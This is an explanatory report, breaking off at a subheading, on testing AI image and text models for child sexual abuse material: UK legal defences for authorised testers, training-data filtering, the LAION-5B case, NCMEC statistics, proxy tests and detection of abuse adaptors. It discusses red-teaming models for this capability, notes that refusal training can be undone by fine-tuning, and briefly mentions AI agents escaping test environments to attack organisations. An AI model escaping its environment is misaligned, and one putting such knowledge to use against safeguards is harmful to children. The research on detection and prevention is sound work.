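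The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the government's attempt to let some people test AI models legally. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a government minister, to make regulations that create defences to certain crimes, but only for people the minister has authorised. The Act alone therefore protects no one until both Houses of Parliament have approved the regulations and the minister has authorised the tester.

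The Act defines testing by its purpose. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether a technology could be used to create it. This wording covers models that offenders have altered as well as ordinary commercial models before release.

#### Which offences it covers

An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of tools for making child abuse images. Lord Hanson of Flint, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, wrote to another peer that the wider version would extend to other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming techniques, as well as to extreme pornography and intimate images shared or made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). It would also apply throughout the UK.

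For child abuse, the list in section 112 includes:

- making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children
- possessing prohibited images of children that are not photographic
- making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or service made or adapted to create child abuse images
- possessing a "paedophile manual", which means advice or guidance on abusing children sexually.

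The offence on manuals matters for text models because, as Thorn's guidance warns, a model can give an offender practical advice on abuse. A tester who saved such an answer could be in possession of illegal guidance. Since the offence is on the list, regulations can protect an authorised tester who keeps the answer as evidence of a failure.

Ministers can change the list in section 112 by regulations, and they may need to. It omits the same Act's offence of possessing pornography in which a participant is, or pretends to be, under 16. The omission is less serious because that offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason to possess the image.

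The offence of making or possessing an image generator carries up to five years in prison and has its own defences. One covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others cover the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A developer that relied on the crime-prevention defence without authorisation would have to prove its purpose after being charged, and the defence covers only the generator, not the images it produces.

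#### Who could test, and under what conditions

The Act doesn't limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. When the UK government announced the plan, it gave AI developers and charities like the IWF as examples. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains to Parliament why ministers need the new powers, adds that the Secretary of State could authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. AISI expects few organisations to be authorised.

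If the government authorised the IWF, a British hotline could do testing that American hotlines may not, and it would have no commercial interest in the results. Developers have that interest, but they can test unreleased versions and fix them quickly, so there is a good case for authorising both.

Section 111 leaves the conditions to the regulations or to the Secretary of State. Ministers could suspend or withdraw an authorisation and charge fees to recover their costs. The government has promised to bring together a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards, which are meant to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support researchers' wellbeing. AISI, which is working on the safeguards with the Home Office, says they will also set clear parameters for the testing.

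Limits on the tests could greatly affect how much illegal material they create. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can produce CSAM can stop at the first failure. Measuring how often it fails takes many more attempts. At a violation rate of 1%, a run of 3,000 attempts would produce about 30 illegal images, each of which the tester would have to secure and eventually destroy. The measured rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, so the experts will have to decide whether that justifies making the extra images.

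The regulations may also create a new offence for testers who break their conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The memorandum says the government is "alive to risks such as an authorised tester failing substantially to comply", and that ministers want to keep the offence as an option while they explore alternatives. A fine seems mild next to a five-year sentence, but the Act leaves it to the regulations whether a tester who breaks the conditions also loses the defence. If so, the original offences would apply again, and they are a far stronger deterrent.

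Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation. The Home Office argues that choosing testers is essentially a contractual or regulatory process, and that new authorisations must come quickly to avoid a gap in testing. The argument is reasonable, but section 111 doesn't require ministers to publish the names of the testers, the conditions or the results, so the public depends on what ministers choose to reveal. A committee of the Scottish Parliament agreed in January 2026 to send questions about the power to the Scottish and UK governments.

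#### Whether anyone can use it yet

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, so ministers can now make regulations. There is no sign that they have made any or authorised a tester. Until they do both, a developer in Britain that asks a model for CSAM faces the same legal risk as before. The government's legislation website lists the offence of possessing a CSAM image generator as not yet in force.

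Even a working defence would apply only to UK offences, and many of the largest developers are American and would still face US law at home. They might have to send a model to an authorised British tester or set up a British team, and would still need legal advice on which results and files they could transfer between the two countries.

It is also unclear how far the defence would cover repairing a model. Lord Hanson told the Lords that the defence could help a company find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs", according to *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The Act protects activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. Keeping a prohibited image briefly so that a colleague can confirm the failure seems to fit that wording. Training a classifier or the model itself on a collection of such images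 is harder to describe as testing. If the regulations don't allow it, developers who find a failure will have to repair the model with the same legal data they use now.

### The dispute over compulsory testing

The UK defence allows testing but does not require it. When the government announced the plan, the NSPCC, a British children's charity, said the law must make such testing compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). The IWF was more positive and said the plan could be "a vital step".

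Ministers had already avoided a commitment several times. In May 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would require safety assessments before AI models went on sale. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), pointed to the planned ban on models optimised to produce CSAM. In July, the minister Feryal Clark explained more clearly that the government believed each field's existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (also on Parallel Parliament).

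After AISI and Thorn published their safety protocol in December 2025, another questioner asked more specifically whether the government would make the protocol's recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. In a written answer on 15 January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan did not say yes or no (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He listed the existing offences, the bill and the Online Safety Act, which requires services to find and remove illegal content, and ended by saying that "no option is off the table". Asked later that month what effect making model testing a legal requirement would have, Narayan gave much the same reply and offered no assessment of the effect (Parallel Parliament).

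The Online Safety Act was a weak basis to rely on at the time because it regulates social media and search services. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that a chatbot running separately from such a service could fall outside Ofcom's powers entirely. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to chatbot providers. That would give those companies a stronger reason to test, but protecting users from illegal content is a different duty from examining a model before release. The extension would also do little about a model that an offender downloads and runs at home.

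By August 2026 Narayan was slightly more open to requiring tests. According to ITPro's *Reports*, the minister told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it proved necessary. The concern then was AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, so the remark is weak evidence of any plan for child safety.

The main argument for a duty to test is that a voluntary scheme attracts the companies that need it least. A developer that doesn't care about the problem won't apply for authorisation, particularly if it must pay a fee and risk committing a new offence. Companies that test also bear costs that their competitors avoid.

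The government plans to authorise only a few organisations, so it can't sensibly require every developer to run a test that most of them may not lawfully run. The law could instead require developers to submit image and video models to an authorised tester, or to carry out proxy tests and show the results to a regulator. Neither duty would cover models released from countries beyond the UK's reach, and the second would be only as effective as the proxy tests. These are arguments about how to design a duty, and none of the written answers addresses them.

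### What guidance and other rules ask of developers

*Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a protocol published by AISI and Thorn, is voluntary and creates no legal duty to test a model before release. (AI-G CSEA stands for AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse.) It gives developers principles for building models that are harder to prompt or adapt for abuse, and gives hosting platforms suggestions for monitoring, controlling access and responding to misuse. AISI says it wants the protocol to become a baseline for the industry and to guide companies on what to do with test results.

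In a January answer, Narayan said that many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed up to the principles of "earlier forms of this guidance", but this does not mean that they have adopted the new protocol. By its own description, the protocol is proportionate and limited to what is technically feasible, which makes it easier for companies to accept. But the protocol leaves the hardest problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data and model output, as open research questions.

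*How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an alliance of technology companies called the Tech Coalition, advises testers to imitate offenders' real behavior while staying within the law. These aims conflict for image models, because testers can't legally make an offender's most obvious request. The guidance doesn't bind companies either.

The IEEE, an international engineering association, has been drafting a standard on child safety in generative models. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so this one's effect will depend on whether regulators and large customers ask for it.

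Some governments do impose duties. ITPro reported in August 2026 that parts of the EU's AI Act requiring proactive testing of models had taken effect, which means the EU compels more testing than the UK does. Australia has binding rules for high-impact generative AI services, although its AI safety institute follows the voluntary British model, according to ITPro. A company with a general duty to test must look for ways people could misuse its model, but criminal law may forbid the most direct way of checking for CSAM, so the company needs other methods.

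### The effect on the people who test

Testers' wellbeing complicates all of these plans. Kale and colleagues warn that testers can be strained both by seeing abuse material and by the psychological demands of adversarial testing. The current ban protects them from much of the first strain but not the second, because a tester who never sees an illegal image may still spend days thinking like an offender and writing conversations in which an adult tries to win a child's trust.

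Direct testing would change that, because someone may have to check the images it creates. Suppose that, in the run of 3,000 attempts described earlier, an automated grader found all 30 illegal images but also wrongly flagged half a percent of the harmless ones. It would flag about 45 images in total. A person would have to open all of them to get an accurate count, and would ideally also look at some of the images the grader passed. Each retest after a repair would require the same work again.

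Better automated grading would reduce the exposure, and Kale and colleagues list how to minimise it as an open research problem. Progress is slow partly because concern about exposure limits the work needed to improve the tools. Kale and colleagues also cite moderators' wellbeing as one reason nobody can guarantee removing every abuse image from a large dataset.

Thorn asks companies to make sure outside contractors support their testers' mental health, but this may be hard to enforce. Pixel Envy says that the AI industry often outsources red teaming to contractors in developing countries, where a company has less direct control over working conditions. The UK government could make support a condition of authorisation, since its expert group must consider researchers' wellbeing. The government hasn't yet said what support it would require, or whether the conditions would cover contractors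 as well as a tester's own staff.

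## Filtering the training data

Developers are not allowed to ask a model for CSAM, but they can choose its training data. They have to filter that data before training, because deleting an image from the dataset later doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. Kale and colleagues call retraining from scratch on clean data the gold standard for undoing that learning, but a large model may cost too much to train twice.

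### Cleaning the data

Cleaning begins with the choice of sources. Thorn's 2024 guidance asks developers to know where their data comes from and to leave out sources that experts know to carry abuse material. It points them to lists of such sites from the IWF and Interpol. Blocking a site takes little effort, and the developer never has to download anything from it. But the lists only cover sites that someone has already found, and offenders also post on ordinary sites that no developer would want to block entirely.

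Some developers rely partly on their data sources to screen out CSAM. Meta told Thorn that it filters all its datasets except those that people have reviewed in full and those from platforms that appear to screen for CSAM already. One of its criteria is whether the platform publicly says that it does so. Any CSAM that such a platform misses can therefore remain in the dataset. Google said that many of its datasets come from sources with protections built in, such as Google Search. It still found CSAM while preparing training data in 2025, though it didn't say how much or which sources it came from.

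The next step is hash matching. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. At the end of 2025, the list held 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies were using it. Matching works well against material that keeps circulating, and much of it does. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

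Some hashes match only exact copies of a file. Others still match after small changes, such as resizing, and the developer chooses how close the match has to be. A loose setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. No setting catches an image that analysts have never seen. The list of hashes also keeps growing, so a dataset that passed a scan last year might fail the same scan today. Thorn advises developers to scan the data they already hold as well as new data.

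Classifiers are meant to catch the unseen material, but most developers can't train one on real abuse images. Some filter for all nudity instead. Mistral AI told Thorn that its classifiers remove all nudity from image data without analysing it further, which also spares its staff from looking at it. On this basis it reported auditing 100% of its datasets for CSAM and exploitation material. Thorn adds in a footnote that the figure refers to nudity filtering. CSAM can look different from other nude images, partly because of its low production quality, and a picture can sexualise a child who is fully dressed.

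When a scan finds suspected CSAM, the developer may have to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, the national reporting system. Thorn notes in its guidance that this duty depends on whether the developer legally counts as a provider of communication or remote computing services, and advises companies to ask a lawyer. It also tells developers who find CSAM in someone else's dataset to notify the maintainers, so that later users don't download the same images.

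### The LAION-5B case

The Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, an index of images and captions from the web that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other leading image models. It found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images among some 5.8 billion entries, and outside experts validated about 1,000 of them, TRT World reported. Until these findings in December 2023, many researchers had thought that image models produced abuse imagery only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children.

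That is roughly one suspected image in every 1.8 million entries. Someone who looked at one image per second, day and night, would come across a suspected image about every three weeks, so spot checks were unlikely to find them. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that LAION's makers had already tried to clean the index with hash matching and keyword searches.

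LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took its datasets down just before the report's release. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from hotlines and other partners. The new version is better, but like any hash-matched dataset, it can still contain abuse material that is not on those lists.

The clean-up also did not change models already trained on the old index. Stanford's report said that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained the most popular model for making explicit imagery, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that the model could not be taken back.

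### What developers find when they scan

Amazon has published the most detailed figures. In 2025 it scanned billions of items from the public web and flagged 1,098,047 images and videos as possible CSAM. It removed all of them before training and reported them to NCMEC. Staff later reviewed the flagged items and confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. Amazon then retracted the other reports.

Amazon set its matching loosely on purpose. Loose matching makes sense for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless files out of billions hardly affects a model. It makes much less sense for reporting, because a hotline has to deal with each report. A developer could remove everything that a loose match flags but report only what a person has confirmed. But at five seconds per item, one person would need about 1,500 hours to check Amazon's flags.

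The reports also lacked detail. NCMEC told the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that they included neither the file nor its hash. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the data came from external sources and that the company lacked details of its origin. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items so that NCMEC can get them taken down. Amazon says it has also improved its detection in 2026, and NCMEC confirms that Amazon's reports became more useful early in the year. Any developer can avoid the problem by storing each file's web address when it collects the data.

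Amazon's scans distorted the best-known American statistic on AI and child abuse. NCMEC announced in *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) that reports linked to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Many people took these to be reports of AI-generated images, and Kale and colleagues describe them that way.

Most of the reports did not involve AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn draws on reporting by Bloomberg and the *New York Times* to show that about 380,000 of them came from Amazon's scans of training data. None of those involved AI-generated material. They make up 78% of the 485,000 total she uses, and would make up 86% of NCMEC's 440,419. NCMEC's total must leave some reports out, since Amazon's 380,000 and the 75,000 that the *Times* attributed to OpenAI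 add up to 455,000. If Amazon's error rate for the whole year also held for those six months, only about 1,500 of its 380,000 reports involved CSAM of any kind.

The confusion began with the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when they found old abuse images in training data, when a user typed a prompt seeking CSAM, and when a model had produced an image. NCMEC has since broken down its total for the whole of 2025, about 1.5 million reports, in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*:

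| What the reports involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other companies' finds in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
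| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | over 133,000 |

About 182,000 reports involved people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it, although the largest group in the table doesn't show how many of them succeeded. This breakdown makes Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" look too optimistic. Companies also label generated files badly. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies had marked just over 11,000.

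### Why removing abuse images is not enough

Thorn's guidance asks developers of open-source models to do their best not to train a model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, because the model may combine them. For models that make people look younger, it says to leave adult sexual content out of the training data.

Developers can remove either sexual content or depictions of children from the training data. Removing sexual content is hard because people disagree about what counts as sexual, and filters miss some of it. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 trained it without images that scored high on an automatic rating for explicit content, but researchers later found that it could still generate explicit images. Detecting children is hard too. Metaphysic, a film-effects company, told Thorn that its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate and that its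 age-estimation tools were generally less accurate.

Researchers can't lawfully check such a filter by asking the model for CSAM, so they have used harmless stand-ins instead.

#### Blonde hair and eyeglasses

Kale and colleagues showed that image models can combine blonde hair and glasses without having seen them together, and measured how many examples this takes. They trained each small model on 4,000 celebrity portraits with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 with glasses and a different hair colour. They then counted how often the models generated a person with glasses and the first hair colour.

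The ability to generate blonde people wearing glasses appeared suddenly. With 750 pictures of glasses in the training data, about 0.1% of the generated images showed this combination, and with 1,000 the share was 1.5%. This suggests that a filter doesn't have to be perfect, because a model rarely makes the combination when the number of examples is below some threshold.

A test with black hair was less encouraging. The researchers steered the model more deliberately, to measure what it could do as well as what it tended to do. With only 64 pictures of glasses, 9% of the images showed the combination, and with 250 pictures 27% did. The hair colour and the method both changed between the tests, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. The result is still a good reason not to judge a filter by a model's ordinary behaviour, since an offender will also steer the model.

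These models were small and made low-resolution faces, and glasses are easy to add to a face. Kale and colleagues don't know how the threshold changes in larger models.

#### Children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues came closer to the real problem by filtering images of children out of the training data. They used wearing glasses as a stand-in for sexually explicit conduct because they reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, including in paintings and in pictures that show only part of a body.

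The researchers first compared more than 20 methods of detecting children in images, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about an image, and searches of the captions. The best method that used only captions found just 59% of the children in one dataset and 68% in the other. Simple word searches also caused false alarms. For example, a search for "brat" flags every caption containing "celebration".

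The best method for CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned images, combined images and captions. It found 93.9% of the children in a sample (the often-quoted 94%) but wrongly flagged 35% of the sample's images without children. The best method for LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million images related to LAION-5B, would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400, so the team used the CC3M method instead. It found 87.3% of the children there.

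They then trained matching pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and asked them for images of children wearing glasses. Paid raters judged the images on a seven-point scale, and an image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers measured difficulty as the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

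After filtering, that took 12 attempts with the CC3M model and 9 with the LAION-Face model, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 22% and 28% of the time, respectively. When software improved the prompts automatically, it took 9 and 7 attempts. Raters were significantly less confident about the filtered models' images than about the unfiltered models', so the filter had an effect, but someone who can try a dozen times would barely notice it.

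The filter had a larger effect on the children's apparent age, which averaged about seven and a half in the unfiltered models' images and about 15 in the filtered models' images. The paper doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, which would leave mostly older children in the training data. If so, this kind of filter protects younger children more than teenagers, though CSAM law protects both equally.

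Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter by asking an existing image model for a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. It failed every time, whether they used the character's name or any of 20 descriptions. Removing a concept completely can therefore stop people who only write prompts. It did not stop people who could fine-tune the model, so they conclude that filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

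The study could make filtering look either worse or better than it is. The researchers couldn't confirm that glasses behave like nudity, which is a far more complex change to a picture. Glasses are probably easier to combine with a child, which would make the filter look worse than it is. The filter also didn't separately remove children wearing glasses, so some of the pictures it missed may have shown that exact combination, a possibility Kale and colleagues ruled out in their own test. But the models were small by industry standards, and Creţu and colleagues expect larger ones to do the task more easily.

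Researchers also tested filtering on its own. A commercial service that checks every request and closes accounts has more chances to stop an offender who needs 12 attempts instead of a few. Using several accounts would partly offset this.

### How few examples are enough?

Suppose a training set contains 5 million pictures of children. The number that remains depends on the share that the filter catches:

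| Share caught | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| 94% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 500 |
| 99.999% | 50 |

A filter that caught 99% of the pictures would be far better than any that Creţu and colleagues tested, but it would still leave 50,000. Kale and colleagues' models began combining concepts after between 64 and 1,000 examples. If those numbers applied to a large model, a filter would have to catch more than 99.98% of the pictures to leave fewer than 1,000, and nearly 99.999% to leave 64.

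It isn't clear that Kale and colleagues' results apply to very large models. A model might need a certain number of examples, or the examples might need to make up a certain share of its training data. In their tests, 64 pictures were about 1.6% of the data. In a set of 2 billion images, 50,000 pictures would be 0.0025%. If the share matters most, a 99% filter could be good enough for a very large model.

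Creţu and colleagues' results don't settle whether the number or the share of remaining pictures of children matters more. Their filter left an estimated 9,800 such pictures in CC3M, about 0.6% of what remained, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, or 2.1%. The LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts, but its training data had both more pictures of children and a larger share of them. An experiment that held one constant and varied the other would be legal and quite cheap, and developers would learn from it which one to reduce.

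Some missed pictures probably matter more than others. A model may learn very little from one that shows a child in the distant background. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which images contribute to the ability, so that developers can focus on detecting those.

If two filters each caught 94% and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 99.6% and leave 18,000 of the 5 million pictures. In practice they would leave more, because some pictures, such as those of a child with their back to the camera, are hard for both. A second filter also adds false alarms. On CC3M, adding a caption search to the best image detector raised the share of children found from 88% to 94%, but it also raised the share of other pictures wrongly flagged from 11% to 35%.

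### Filtering for text models

The evidence for filtering is stronger for text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with text about dangerous biology removed. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats compared with models trained on the full data, without any observed loss in unrelated abilities. The effect largely persisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed subject. However, the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

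Creţu and colleagues found almost the opposite when they fine-tuned image models, probably because the researchers had removed a different kind of data. Knowledge of biological threats is a large body of specialised facts, and a model that never read them can't easily work them out. But drawing a child with glasses takes two everyday concepts, and the model has seen at least one of them thousands of times.

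Exploitation text falls somewhere between the two. Practical advice on abusing a child or hiding the abuse is specialised, so removing it from the data may work much as it did for biology. Grooming messages are harder to prevent this way, because most of them consist of ordinary friendly language. A model that can write a kind message to a lonely teenager can also write one that an offender could use, even if its training data contained no grooming conversations.

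Kale and colleagues cite O'Brien's study and another by Maini and colleagues (2025) as evidence that filtering can minimise harmful abilities in language models. They argue that child safety needs stronger, formal guarantees. No filtering study offers those yet for text or images.

### What filtering costs

Creţu and colleagues' filter removed 27% of the pictures in CC3M, though only about 7% showed children. By that estimate, roughly three out of four removed pictures showed no child.

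Filtering mostly caused no significant change in a standard measure of image quality, but it did affect particular subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in that dataset had children in them. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. A more precise filter fixed some of these problems on LAION-Face, but on CC3M it created new ones, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. A developer could reasonably accept worse pictures of playgrounds to protect children, but the choice would be harder if the filter were as easy to get around as this one.

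Medicine could lose more from filtering. Kale and colleagues give children's medical images as an example of material that is hard to separate from what a filter should remove. A nudity filter might discard pictures of rashes or injuries that a model meant to help paediatricians needs. But such a model doesn't have to generate pictures, so a developer could keep medical images for a system that only analyses them and leave them out of the data for an image generator.

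Filtering text for child protection raises a similar problem. A filter that removed all the literature on recognising grooming, because it describes offenders' tactics, could leave a model less able to help a worried parent or a moderator. Filtering by purpose would be better than filtering by topic, but it is harder to automate because text meant to protect children shares much of its vocabulary with text meant to help offenders.

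Filters can also treat groups of people unequally. Creţu and colleagues point out that if a filter removes some kinds of picture within a category more often than others, the remaining data will be biased, however large the dataset. They noticed that models trained on filtered data produced more pictures of mothers wearing head coverings, but they did not measure this.

Skin tone is a particular worry because many detectors estimate age from faces. If a detector missed more children with darker skin, more of their pictures would stay in the data, and the model would be better able to depict them, so the filter would protect them less. If the detector instead mistook more darker-skinned adults for children, the model would be trained on fewer pictures of those adults and depict them less well. Creţu and colleagues included a detector designed to be equally accurate across races, but it wasn't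 among the best at finding children overall. A developer that picks a filter by its overall detection rate could therefore unknowingly choose one whose accuracy varies more between groups, unless it also measures the errors for each group.

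## Testing for a capability without producing illegal material

No filter that researchers have tested removes every picture it should from a model's training data, so developers still have to find out what the finished model can do. US law prohibits them from testing this by asking the model for an abuse image. They can instead test related abilities that are legal to test, or examine the model's internals without letting it produce a picture.

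### Thorn's two-part proxy test

The best-known proxy test comes from a footnote in Thorn's 2024 guidance. Testers check whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including content that depicts a specific individual. Separately, they check whether it can produce photorealistic or other representations of children. If the model readily does both and combines concepts well, Thorn takes this as a possible sign that it could readily produce CSAM. According to the footnote, researchers still don't know exactly when and how models combine concepts.

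Thorn gives no formula for the inference. The simplest one multiplies three scores. The third score comes from harmless pairs, such as a hairstyle and a type of hat, that never appeared together in the training data. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that yield adult sexual content | 80% | 2% |
| Attempts that yield a realistic child | 90% | 90% |
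| Harmless pairs combined successfully | 50% | 50% |
| Estimated risk (the three multiplied) | 36% | 0.9% |

By this estimate, model A is forty times as risky as model B. Both numbers could be badly wrong.

The estimate for model A is too high if the harmless pairs are easier to combine than the prohibited one. Adding a hat, for example, changes little else in a picture. If the model succeeded at the real combination only a tenth as often as at the harmless ones, the true figure would be 3.6%. The estimate would also be too high if the developer had trained the model to refuse this particular combination, since none of the three scores would reflect that.

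The estimate for model B is too low if the model learned what adult sexual content looks like and scores 2% only because its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who has the model's parameters can undo that training. If the first score then went back to 80%, the estimate would be 36%, the same as for model A. The estimate is also too low if abuse images slipped into the training data, because the model could then have learned the combination directly.

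The second score is usually uninformative for a general-purpose image model, which can almost certainly draw children because users want pictures of families and schools. The result therefore depends on the adult-content score and the combination score. The combination score is the hardest to trust, partly because outsiders can't be sure which pairs are new to the model unless the developer shares its training data.

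Thorn's guidance separates models that can't generate CSAM from three kinds that can: those that do so when explicitly prompted, those that do so inadvertently, and those that someone has optimised for the purpose. High scores on the proxy test suggest that a model can generate CSAM, but they don't show whether it might do so in response to an innocent request. To help with assessments, Thorn also offers prompts that it knows make particular models produce CSAM, but running them on a new model would seem to raise the same legal problem that the proxy test is supposed to avoid.

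### Evaluation without generation

Models optimised for abuse need a different test, and researchers have made the most progress on testing these. Offenders often build them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing power, leaves the original "base" model unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adaptor. Hobbyists use the same technique to teach a model an art style or a cartoon character.

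Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn showed in *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) that software can often recognise an abuse adaptor without generating any images. They asked whether someone had fine-tuned the adaptor directly on material from a prohibited category, which is a narrower question than whether a model can produce CSAM.

#### How the method works

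The models in the study are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The method, called Gaussian probing, has four steps:

1. Load the adaptor into its base model.
2. Feed the model random noise with no prompt, and let it run for 30 steps.
3. At each step, record the activations, which are the numbers passing through chosen layers inside the network.
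4. Average these numbers over all the steps and over many samples of noise, and give the result to a simple classifier.

The fingerprint of an adaptor is Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ), where νⱼ is one of m noise samples, T is the number of steps and Hₜ is the activation recorded at step t. The software never converts the model's internal state into a picture.

This plausibly works because an adaptor makes a fairly small change to the model, so the activations shift roughly in proportion to it. Averaging over noise emphasises the changes that affect what the model computes. A diffusion model also normally starts from noise, so testers don't have to guess what an offender would type.

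The researchers could have tuned the noise to get a stronger signal, but they chose not to because they worried that the tuned inputs might generate CSAM and that tuning them could count as intent to generate it.

#### Validation on legal adult content

To develop the method, the team trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They first used Thorn's detection software to remove suspected CSAM from the images. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't use them to tell the two groups apart. Gaussian probing separated the groups almost perfectly, and so did a rival method that used compressed copies of the adaptors' raw weights.

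In a harder test, the classifier had to recognise adult content from datasets it had not been trained on. The raw-weight method did better than probing on two of the three base models. The team then checked whether each method could tell apart two datasets of the same kind, such as two sets of ordinary photographs. The raw-weight method often could, so it was partly picking up quirks of the datasets. On two base models, probing was close to guessing at this task but still good at separating adult from ordinary content, which is what an auditor wants. On the third, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), probing seemed to pick up some dataset quirks too.

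The researchers then tried about 1,000 SDXL adaptors that the public had uploaded to Civitai. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful adaptor above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both methods scored about 0.92. After the team altered the adaptors without changing their behaviour, the raw-weight method fell to 0.83, while probing scored 0.94. Offenders are likely to try changes like this, so the second result matters more.

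#### The test on real abuse adaptors

Finally, the team tested adaptors that offenders had specialised for CSAM. These stayed with organisations that the law allows to hold them, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier sorted adaptors into ordinary, adult and abuse. It caught every abuse adaptor:

| Base model | Abuse adaptors tested | Missed | Highest true miss rate consistent with this | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged as abuse |
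|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | about 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | about 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | about 4% | 4.2% |

The fourth column applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to these small samples. This assumes that the adaptors are a random sample of those offenders make. Nobody outside the project can check that assumption because the team withheld how it obtained and verified the adaptors. That was sensible, since the details could help people find them.

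Zewe's MIT News article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method as 100 percent accurate at identifying abuse adaptors. That figure is the share of abuse adaptors caught and doesn't count false alarms. The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors as abuse, though Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may be abuse adaptors that nobody had noticed on Civitai.

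That could well be true, but it is hard to settle. A moderator who doubts a flag on a photograph can look at it, but one who doubts a flag on an adaptor can't lawfully use it to generate an image, at least in the US. At a false alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 harmless adaptors would produce 1,000 flags that reviewers would have to resolve some other way.

The classifier may also be partly recognising where an adaptor came from, because the harmless adaptors came from Civitai and the abuse adaptors came from elsewhere. The earlier tests make this less likely for probing than for raw weights, though they are less reassuring for SDXL. Computing and security constraints limited the team to four noise samples per adaptor on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 512 on the other two models.

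The method also doesn't assess the base model. If a base model can already combine children with adult sexual content, an offender may not need an adaptor, and the classifier would have nothing to flag. Zewe reports that the team next wants to test more adaptors and find out whether probing works on base models. Until then, the method can find models that someone has specialised for abuse, but a developer can't use it to show that its own new model is safe.

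### Other ways to avoid making an image

#### Reading the weights alone

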